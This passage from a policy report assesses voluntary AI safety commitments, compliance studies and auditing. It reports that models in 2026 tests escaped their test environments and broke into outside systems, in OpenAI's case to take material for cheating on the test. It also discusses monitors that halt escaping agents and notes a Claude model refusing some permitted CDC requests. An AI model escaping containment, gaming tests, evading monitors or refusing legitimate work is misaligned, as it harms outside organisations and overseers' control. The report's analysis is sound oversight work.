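The four layers of the September 2026 accord deal with what models can do and whether companies' controls work. They don't require a board committee to look at discrimination, though one could choose to. The three priorities that Macron named for the Paris Call, as reported by Stanciuc, don't mention rights either. In the Call, governments promised confidential channels for systemic risks, but someone wrongly refused a loan by a model would struggle to show that the refusal was a systemic risk.

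The Dumfries House Principles come closest to the language of human rights. They include human dignity and fairness, and call for models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to LaCasse. Dignity is also in the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But a rejected job applicant can't tell from a principle of fairness whether she may ask for an explanation, a second decision or compensation.

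### The 2024 pledges on sexual abuse

Two pledges from 2024 were much more specific. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. On 23 April 2024, ten companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to principles from Thorn, a child protection organisation, and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit.

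The companies promised to look for abuse material in their training data, remove it and report confirmed cases to the authorities. They also promised to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content in that data. A model trained on both can combine them to produce abuse images, even if its training data contained none.

The second pledge concerned image-based sexual abuse, which includes making or sharing sexual images of people without their consent. The White House announced it on 12 September 2024. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to source their datasets responsibly and protect them from such images. All except Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages, also promised to test for abusive output during development and to remove nude images from training data where that suited the model's purpose.

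Companies could agree on these details because hardly anyone defends the material, much of which is illegal. The harm is also severe by the UN's test, since victims can rarely get every copy of an image deleted. Engineers can also act on "remove these images from the dataset" far more easily than on "respect dignity".

Even so, both pledges deal mostly with prevention. If a girl's classmates make a fake nude picture of her, she needs someone to take it down quickly, and neither pledge gives her a way to demand that from the developer whose model they used.

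| Text | Rights or related values | Who took part | Remedy for people harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI charter | Privacy, against attackers; bias excluded | Companies; committee seats for academic, non-profit and government bodies | None |
| Frontier Model Forum mandates | None by name; focus on severe public harm | Member companies | None |
| 2023 White House commitments | Discrimination, privacy, children | Companies, US officials; 20 other governments consulted | None |
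| Seoul commitments | None by name; research on societal risks | Companies, host governments | None |
| September 2026 accord | None in its four layers | Companies, US officials | None in its four layers |
| Paris Call | None among Macron's three priorities | Governments, companies, researchers | Channels for reporting systemic risks |
| Dumfries House Principles | Dignity, fairness, human control | Companies, civil society, government | None announced |
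| Child safety principles, 2024 | Protection of children from sexual abuse | Companies, two non-profits | Reports to authorities |
| Image-based sexual abuse pledge, 2024 | Protection from sexual images made or shared without consent | Companies and other data providers, US officials | None from model developers |

### A secure model that identifies protesters

Suppose a developer sells a model to a country's interior ministry. The ministry uses it to match faces in photographs of a peaceful demonstration with identity-card records, then sends police to the protesters' homes. The developer and the ministry have followed CoSAI's guidance well, and no attacker gets in. The developer signed the model, each official has a separate account, the system can open only the databases it needs, and a log records every search.

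A security team would find nothing to report, and under the accord an auditor could confirm that all the developer's controls worked. The Seoul thresholds wouldn't apply unless the developer had chosen to include surveillance among its severe risks.

Human rights due diligence would begin before the sale. The developer would examine how the ministry had treated demonstrators in the past, and would consult local journalists and civil liberties groups if it could do so without endangering them. It would probably rate the risk as very severe, because protesters could face prison or torture, one photograph can expose thousands of people, and the developer could not undo the harm once the police had identified them. GNI already encourages makers of network equipment to examine customers, especially governments, before a sale.

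The developer might refuse the contract. But police can have good reason to identify someone who set fire to a building during a protest, so the developer might instead limit searches to people suspected of specific violent crimes and require a judge to approve each search. These limits would work only if the country had independent judges and the developer could find out about violations.

If the developer had tuned the model for photographs of crowds, it would have contributed to any abuse and should help provide a remedy. If the ministry had bought general access through a cloud provider, the developer might only be linked to the abuse, and would have to rely on its leverage over the ministry. A single developer has little leverage when the ministry can quickly change suppliers. The Guiding Principles suggest that companies gain leverage by working with others. A coalition would be an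 obvious place to do that, but none of the coalition texts in the table sets shared conditions for sales to governments.

### A shared list of suspicious users

Some of the technical traces that members of the Frontier Model Forum may share about attackers could point to a particular person.

Suppose a developer has 10 million users, of whom 100 are trying to build a biological weapon. Its automated filter catches 99 of them but also flags one innocent user in a thousand. It therefore flags about 10,000 innocent people, who make up 99% of everyone it flags. If investigators then clear 99% of these innocent people and keep all 99 dangerous users on the list, about half the people still on it are innocent.

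If a developer sent its rivals a list of accounts flagged by its filter and they all closed those accounts, a virologist or a novelist could lose access to every leading model without knowing why. People who write in languages the filter handles badly would suffer most. Sharing the list could therefore affect freedom of expression and protection from discrimination as well as privacy.

The companies still have a strong reason to share information about dangerous users, because someone whom one developer bans can open an account with another in minutes, and the potential victims have a right to life. International human rights law allows limits on privacy and expression if they are lawful, necessary and proportionate.

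Members can often share a technique, such as a new jailbreak, so that rivals can protect their own models without learning who used it. When a member needs to identify someone, it could share only cases that an investigator had confirmed and set a date for deleting the record. Recipients could agree to check their own evidence before closing an account. The sender would need to keep a list of recipients so that it could tell all of them about any mistake. Users also need some way to appeal, although a company might reasonably delay telling a suspect during a police investigation.

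The Forum's limits on how members use shared information would bar them from using such a list for marketing. But the agreement is private, so users can't tell whether members may exchange identities or must correct errors. The Forum could commission an independent review without publishing any warnings. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist content, commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR that was published in 2021.

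### Anthropic and the US defence department

In 2026 the best-known limit on government use of AI came from one company's contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave the defence department more freedom than ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

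In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare.

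The department held that suppliers should have no veto over military decisions. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that many other vendors had "never raised" them. He said this while negotiating, and it doesn't prove that no other developer had doubts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

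Two courts have ruled on the dispute because the department made two designations under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and violated the first statute. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

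The California ruling was still in effect after that decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

The department has a serious argument, because voters in a democracy can remove a government that misuses its army but not the board of an AI company. Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate public work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. However, under the Guiding Principles, companies should respect human rights even where the law requires less, so a company that accepts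 every lawful use can still fail to meet the principles.

Anthropic's limits fall short of the UN standard too. They protect only Americans from mass surveillance, although everyone has a right to privacy. The objection to autonomous warfare depends on how reliable Claude is, so it could disappear as models improve. Anthropic also couldn't enforce either limit technically or see directly how the department used its models, so it had no good way to track compliance. The California court accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

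A limit held by one company therefore protects people only while customers can't easily get the same service elsewhere. If several developers had independently kept the same two limits, the department would have found it harder to replace Anthropic. They might have faced a claim of organising a boycott, however, if they had agreed to refuse together. Four days after the appeals court's decision, Amodei signed the September 2026 accord alongside five other companies. None of its four layers includes either limit.

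### The case for narrow technical bodies

Supporters of narrow coalitions can reply that bodies like CoSAI get things done because they avoid contested values. Every CoSAI sponsor wants model files without hidden code. If CoSAI's engineers had also needed to agree on what counts as hateful content, a question they have no special authority to settle, they might never have finished their paper on signing models. CoSAI planned from the start to cooperate with other organisations and avoid duplicating their work.

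GNI's history supports this view. It limited itself to two rights and mostly to government demands, yet it did not complete its first assessments, which covered only three companies, until 2013–2014. A coalition that tried to cover every human right might have achieved much less.

The argument is convincing for a file format or a digital signature. It is weaker for the Frontier Model Forum's exchange of threat information, because members must decide which users are suspicious before sharing information about them. It also doesn't fit the White House accord, which senior executives signed on behalf of whole companies.

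Dividing the work also leaves gaps unless someone takes on the rest. GNI covers demands for a dissident's messages, but not a biased hiring model. Under the Guiding Principles, coalitions based on human rights standards should make sure that affected people have an effective way to complain. CoSAI isn't that kind of coalition, so this expectation probably doesn't apply to it. Its sponsors are still individually responsible for whatever its charter leaves out.

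A technical body could help without settling disputes over values. CoSAI's Risk Map already lists assets, risks and controls. It could also list the people outside the organisation whom each system might harm, including when the system works as intended. Engineers who disagree about hate speech could still agree that a face-matching system affects everyone in the photographs it processes.

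## Whether signatories have kept their commitments

Suppose two developers promise that only employees who need a model's weights will be able to open them. One restricts access this way but never says so publicly. The other publishes an access policy that its engineers ignore. An outsider reading their websites would wrongly conclude that only the second developer had kept its promise.

Researchers who study pledges from outside can usually see only what companies disclose, so a low score can mean either that a company broke its promise or that it published little about keeping it. For example, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI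 Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The scoring excluded leaks, press reports and anything published after 31 December 2024.

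The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four points). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had at least 15 months to act and publish.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
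| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

The figure for watermarking is misleading. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them the full four points, equal to Apple's entire score, because they had nothing to watermark. The companies that did make such models still averaged about 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

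Scoring the companies required a lot of judgement, as the commitment on societal risks shows. Companies had committed "generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and working to manage AI's risks. Wang and colleagues created an indicator for each of the first four but left out managing AI's risks, which is so broad that almost any safety work would satisfy it.

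Wang and colleagues then had to decide what would earn a point. For the trust and safety indicator, a company had to identify a trust and safety team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection did this, while twelve companies got the point for safety research. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and another child protection organisation, although the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. A stricter scorer could have refused Meta the point, since the White House text does not settle how to score such a case.

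Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The overall scores are therefore reliable enough to distinguish OpenAI from Apple, but a difference of one or two points between companies means little.

Companies sometimes judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues gave neither claim a point for the relevant commitment.

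### Why companies withhold security details

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. (One of the tables in the study gives Palantir all three points, which would raise the average from 17% to 23%, but the text lists Palantir among the eleven.)

A zero here is particularly weak evidence of a broken promise. A company that described where it stores its weights, or how it looks for disloyal employees, could help a thief avoid the controls. Wang and colleagues also point out that a company may not have the right to publish information it has shared with a government or another company. Apart from the commitment to report on their models, the signatories never promised to publish evidence of what they had done. Some signatories do little model development, so they had few weights to protect.

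These reasons justify keeping some details secret, but not complete silence. A developer can confirm that it has a programme to detect insider threats without publishing the warning signs it looks for. Each of the three indicators was met in public by at least one company. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider threat programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and controls on access.

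### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored highest

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical guidance partly meant to help companies keep their commitments. This may have contributed to its members' higher scores, but the comparison does not establish that it did.

The scoring slightly favours members. Four of the 30 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those gives a point for belonging to a forum that exchanges information about risks. Most companies that earned this point did so by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. Recalculating the published scores without all four indicators still gives an average of about 73% for members and 42% for the others.

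Wang and colleagues' weighting doesn't explain the gap either. Their overall score gives each indicator equal weight, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts for more than twice as much as red-teaming. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, members average 72% and the others about 35%.

The effect of signing early is hard to separate from that of Forum membership. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. But the July group was Inflection and the six companies now in the Forum, so comparing early and late signers is almost the same as comparing members and non-members. Inflection, which never joined the Forum, scored 37%. This suggests that signing early did little by itself, though one company isn't enough to prove it.

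The companies' line of business explains the result better than their size does. All six members develop general-purpose models at or near the frontier, and most of the commitments fit that work better than they fit Adobe's or Palantir's. Size explains the result poorly because Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which were much smaller than Google or Microsoft, came first and second.

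The Forum's admission conditions also favour companies that already have good practices, so members could score well even if joining changed nothing. This selection probably accounts for most of the gap. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their data can't show whether the Forum had any effect. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and scoring them before and after that date could have shown whether their scores changed.

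### Who published a framework after Seoul

The main promise in the Seoul commitments is easier to check, because each signatory was supposed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of those that have.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published nothing that METR could list: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither, though a more lenient count might include both, for a total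 of 14.

Zhang and colleagues noted that none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework. They added that five signatories from other countries hadn't published one either, so the problem was not specific to China.

Neither figure seems to have improved since. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) still counted 12 developers with published frameworks in September 2026, 19 months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on evidence up to 3 June, lists Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as signatories without a published framework. Since the total had not risen by September, MiniMax and 01.AI had presumably not published one either.

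Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office. It may therefore have an unpublished framework that officials can read. That would be better than having no framework, but it wouldn't fulfill a promise to publish one.

### What the published frameworks promise

A company could keep its promise to publish a framework with a document that commits it to very little. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 published frameworks:

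| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

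According to METR's lists, by the end of 2025 only six of the 20 signatories had published a framework with all three main parts of the Seoul promise: capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, and conditions for halting deployment. The six were Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework had none of the three parts.

METR's table shows only whether an element is present, but the wording can matter just as much. In the version METR quotes, Meta wrote that if a model reached its critical risk threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Meta itself would judge whether the model had reached the threshold, but an outsider can tell what would break the promise. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it could use none of them and still keep its commitment.

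*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the same 12 companies' frameworks by a much more demanding standard. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, drew up 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

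Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median was 20%. For example, Anthropic's framework described in detail a position much like an executive risk officer. Eight companies had nothing similar, although creating such a position requires no scientific advance.

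The Seoul commitments never required most of the 65 practices, so these percentages, including Anthropic's 34%, don't measure how well companies kept their promises. Nuclear operators can also learn from decades of accidents and near-accidents, whereas AI developers are trying to plan for capabilities that don't exist yet.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although signatories of the Seoul commitments had promised to define when a severe risk would become intolerable. Many frameworks relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had exceeded the limit.

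Stelling and colleagues assessed documents and warn that a company's practice may differ from its framework. Engineers may be careful even if their company's framework is vague, and a company may neglect a well-written framework.

### Promises that change after publication

A company can avoid breaking its framework by rewriting it. Anthropic had published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the February 2026 version.

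Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and traced each commitment across them. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what would trigger the action, or how firm the obligation was. About 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document or a non-binding section.

That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, more than 50 of which came from a single revision by Meta. Counting them as changes lowers the share of weakenings to just under half. The frameworks gained new commitments while many existing ones became weaker. Zhu's method also counts a small change in wording the same as the loss of an important safeguard, so the percentages don't measure how much protection the public gained or lost.

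Readers often couldn't learn about these changes from the companies' own explanations. Zhu examined eight revisions that came with an announcement or a list of changes. In 30% of the material changes, the company didn't identify the change. In another 34%, it mentioned the commitment or its general type without explaining what had happened to it. Google, for instance, had set one threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. It described its capability levels as "sharpened" when it announced the next version, which removed the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates".

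Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. They did not fully identify the change in 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write the announcements may be more interested in what is new.

AI models did much of the classification for the study, and Zhu was the only person who checked it. The models disagreed mainly about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The figure for changes that companies didn't identify at all is therefore more reliable than the combined figure of 64%.

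If an assessor compares a company's conduct with its latest framework, the company will look better each time it weakens a promise. The Seoul text is a steadier standard because no signatory can edit it alone. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. In METR's comparison, all four were among the six companies whose frameworks contained the main parts of the Seoul promise, so a new count might well be lower.

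### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and current harms.

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
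| Z.ai | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| xAI | F |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |

The experts graded companies on what they think a responsible company should do, which is much more than any pledge requires. The grades also show that signing pledges is a poor predictor of a company's practices. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and the Paris Call but came last, behind Alibaba, which signed none of them and came sixth.

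Openness probably influenced the grades as well. The institute sent every company a survey, and the five that answered took the top five places. Answering was one of the 37 indicators, and the survey let companies describe practices they hadn't published. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to answer, so the survey doesn't necessarily explain the top five's lead. But a careful company that disclosed little would have had trouble getting a good grade.

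The index lists Anthropic's safety framework as published and "substantially implemented", based on Anthropic's own survey response. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also couldn't assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Three years after the first White House signing, outsiders still had little evidence about the promise to protect weights, one of the most important that companies made.

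### What companies would have done without a pledge

Suppose ten developers promise to red-team their models, and eight are doing it a year later. If seven of the eight were already red-teaming before they signed, the pledge changed the behaviour of at most one company, even though 80% of signatories kept it.

Wang and colleagues recorded what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, but had no matching score from before July 2023. They therefore can't separate the pledge's effects from what companies were already doing or would soon have done anyway. The other assessments have the same limitation. Researchers have no comparison group like the one King and Lenox used for chemical companies, because almost every leading American AI developer signed the White House commitments. xAI didn't, but one company is too few for a useful comparison.

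The safety frameworks provide a little more evidence. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the pledge can't have caused that one. But most of the 12 appeared after Seoul, and all of them came from companies that signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which didn't sign, had published none by June 2026. A public promise with a deadline could plausibly have pushed some companies to publish, or to publish sooner. However, companies that already planned to write a framework had the least reason to refuse to sign. The EU and California have since begun to regulate such frameworks, which makes it harder to credit the pledge for later improvements.

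The evidence on whether the pledges reduced harm is even weaker. Wang and colleagues counted disclosed practices, while METR, SaferAI and Zhu studied the text of frameworks. The Future of Life Institute grades current harms using safety benchmarks and reports of serious incidents, but it warns that these probably understate the real damage. Even a complete count of incidents would be hard to interpret, because more people use AI each year and the models can do more. Incidents could rise even if the pledges prevented many others.

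OpenAI had the highest score for keeping the White House commitments, but two of its models later broke into Hugging Face. The score covered the company's disclosures up to the end of 2024, so the break-in doesn't prove it wrong. However, OpenAI could have earned all 30 points and still had the same accident, because none of the indicators measures whether a developer can keep a model inside its test environment.

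## What can make a commitment dependable

Keeping a promise prevents harm only if the promised action works. People who discuss pledges often conflate four claims: that a company made a promise, that it kept it, that the promised action works, and that fewer people were harmed as a result.

Suppose six developers promise to run a monitor that halts any AI agent trying to leave its test environment.

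| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a coalition can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The developers made the promise | A signed, dated text | All of it |
| They run the monitor | Records from inside each company, and someone with enough access to check them | A rule that members must let a checker in |
| The monitor works | Staged escape attempts, including some that try to fool the monitor | A common test and pooled results |
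| Fewer agents cause harm outside | Incident counts for developers with and without the monitor | Members' figures only |

Showing that a monitor is reliable takes many tests. After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. If testers stage 300 escape attempts and the monitor stops them all, it could still miss 1% of real attempts. A developer whose agents made 10,000 attempts a year might see 100 succeed. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and even those would prove little if real attempts looked different from the staged ones.

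A coalition can't gather the evidence on harm by itself. No law makes AI developers report every escape attempt the way chemical plants had to report toxic emissions, so a coalition could publish its members' figures and still have nothing to compare them with.

### The testing incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an unusually automated attack on its systems, which it had reported to the police without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible, as Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The models got out of the test environment and took material from Hugging Face that helped them cheat on the test. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that OpenAI had missed several chances,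 going back to late May, to notice what its models were doing, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests. An outside testing company had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet, but the models' instructions said they had no internet access. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its announcement had not noticed the access.

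That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had also broken into another organisation's systems during a test (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Meta learned of the breach from Irregular, the company running the test (Maundrill, 2026, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*). Irregular had also run the tests behind Anthropic's first three incidents and a separate one at OpenAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported problems in its own tests of OpenAI and Anthropic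 models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House and Seoul commitments | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Frontier Model Forum and CoSAI | Member of both | Member of both | Member of both |
| EU Code of Practice | Signed | Signed | Declined in 2025 |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face saw the attack; outside testers found later cases | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Irregular |
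| What followed | Paused some training, brought in outside assessors, began rewriting its safety framework | Paused outside hacking tests, added real-time monitoring, set rules for testers | Opened an investigation and promised a full account |

These incidents happened while the companies were keeping their 2023 promise to red-team their models for cyber risks, and the tests did reveal how capable the models were. But none of the pledges they had signed specifically covered keeping a model inside its test environment, and outsiders bore the consequences. The September 2026 accord, two months after the Hugging Face incident, added a promise that models would not hack into systems in unintended ways.

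A company can also work hard on security and still overlook the area where a problem starts. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a system the company didn't monitor by default. Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, was surprised that none of the three developers had been watching such tests in real time.

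Both companies have since changed their controls. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Anthropic asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to seal the environment, check it before each test, and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

A coalition could do this work well. One testing company served all three developers, as ITPro noted in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, so a single set of rules for testers could have protected all of them. The Frontier Model Forum publishes too little about its private channel for outsiders to know whether any warning passed through it. OpenAI's public disclosure, however, demonstrably helped, because it led Anthropic to look.

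### What an outside auditor needs

The accord gives its signatories until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor. An auditor could supply the evidence that companies keep their promises and that their controls work, but only if it has enough access.

OpenAI says outside teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, using their own methods. Testing a model shows what it can do, but an auditor also has to examine the company to find out whether anyone responds to warnings.

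Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

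OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. That is reasonable for a pilot, but without the restriction on conversations, an auditor might have heard about two problems from employees. One of OpenAI's own teams had seen some of the unusual behaviour in May. Staff concerns about model security had also gone unheeded for months before the break-in, according to a *New York Times* report that Duball cites.

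The auditor also needs criteria. OpenAI wants assessors to examine safety claims and safety cases (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test. "Our models are safe" is too vague to audit, but "No model in this test environment can reach the internet" would be disproved if a single model got through. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. OpenAI still describes full safety cases as something it is working towards.

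When a company puts its safety argument in writing, outsiders can assess it and reject it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR read the report along with non-public material and concluded, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support that claim. The models could still be harmless, but the review shows that an assessor who depends on a company for access can still disagree with it in public.

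Payment is a subtler problem, since the accord has each company hire its own auditor. Some of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant wrongly, and the plants cut their pollution.

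A coalition could copy this by pooling its members' audit fees and letting someone else assign the auditors. But few organisations can do the work. METR investigated OpenAI's incident, is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, and also reviews Anthropic. OpenAI's programme has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. These rules help with individual assessors but don't increase the number of organisations to choose from.

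OpenAI's principles for assessors give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a working attack. An auditor could discourage abuse of these terms by stating how many redactions the company requested and whether any affected the conclusions.

None of these assessors can stop a release. Under the accord, a board committee must ensure that the company fixes what auditors find, so the decision stays inside the company. The company can also decide which assessors get access to its models. According to an ITPro headline, Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK institute, the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that it tested a pre-release version of the next model.

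A company could give its auditor more influence by promising not to release a model until the board has read the auditor's report. If the company made that promise on its own, it would avoid the antitrust problems that a release rule agreed with other companies could cause.

### When a broken promise is deception

Besides enforcing antitrust law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

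Suppose a developer's website says that outside experts test every model before release, but the developer released its last two models untested. The FTC would have a good case because the statement is specific, false and about safety. Its case would be weak against a company that promised to "prioritise" research on societal risks and then did very little.

A promise about future conduct can become deceptive even if it was sincere when made. A developer that sincerely promised in 2023 to test its models, then changed its mind in 2026, did not necessarily deceive anyone in 2023, but it may be deceiving customers now if it still displays the promise.

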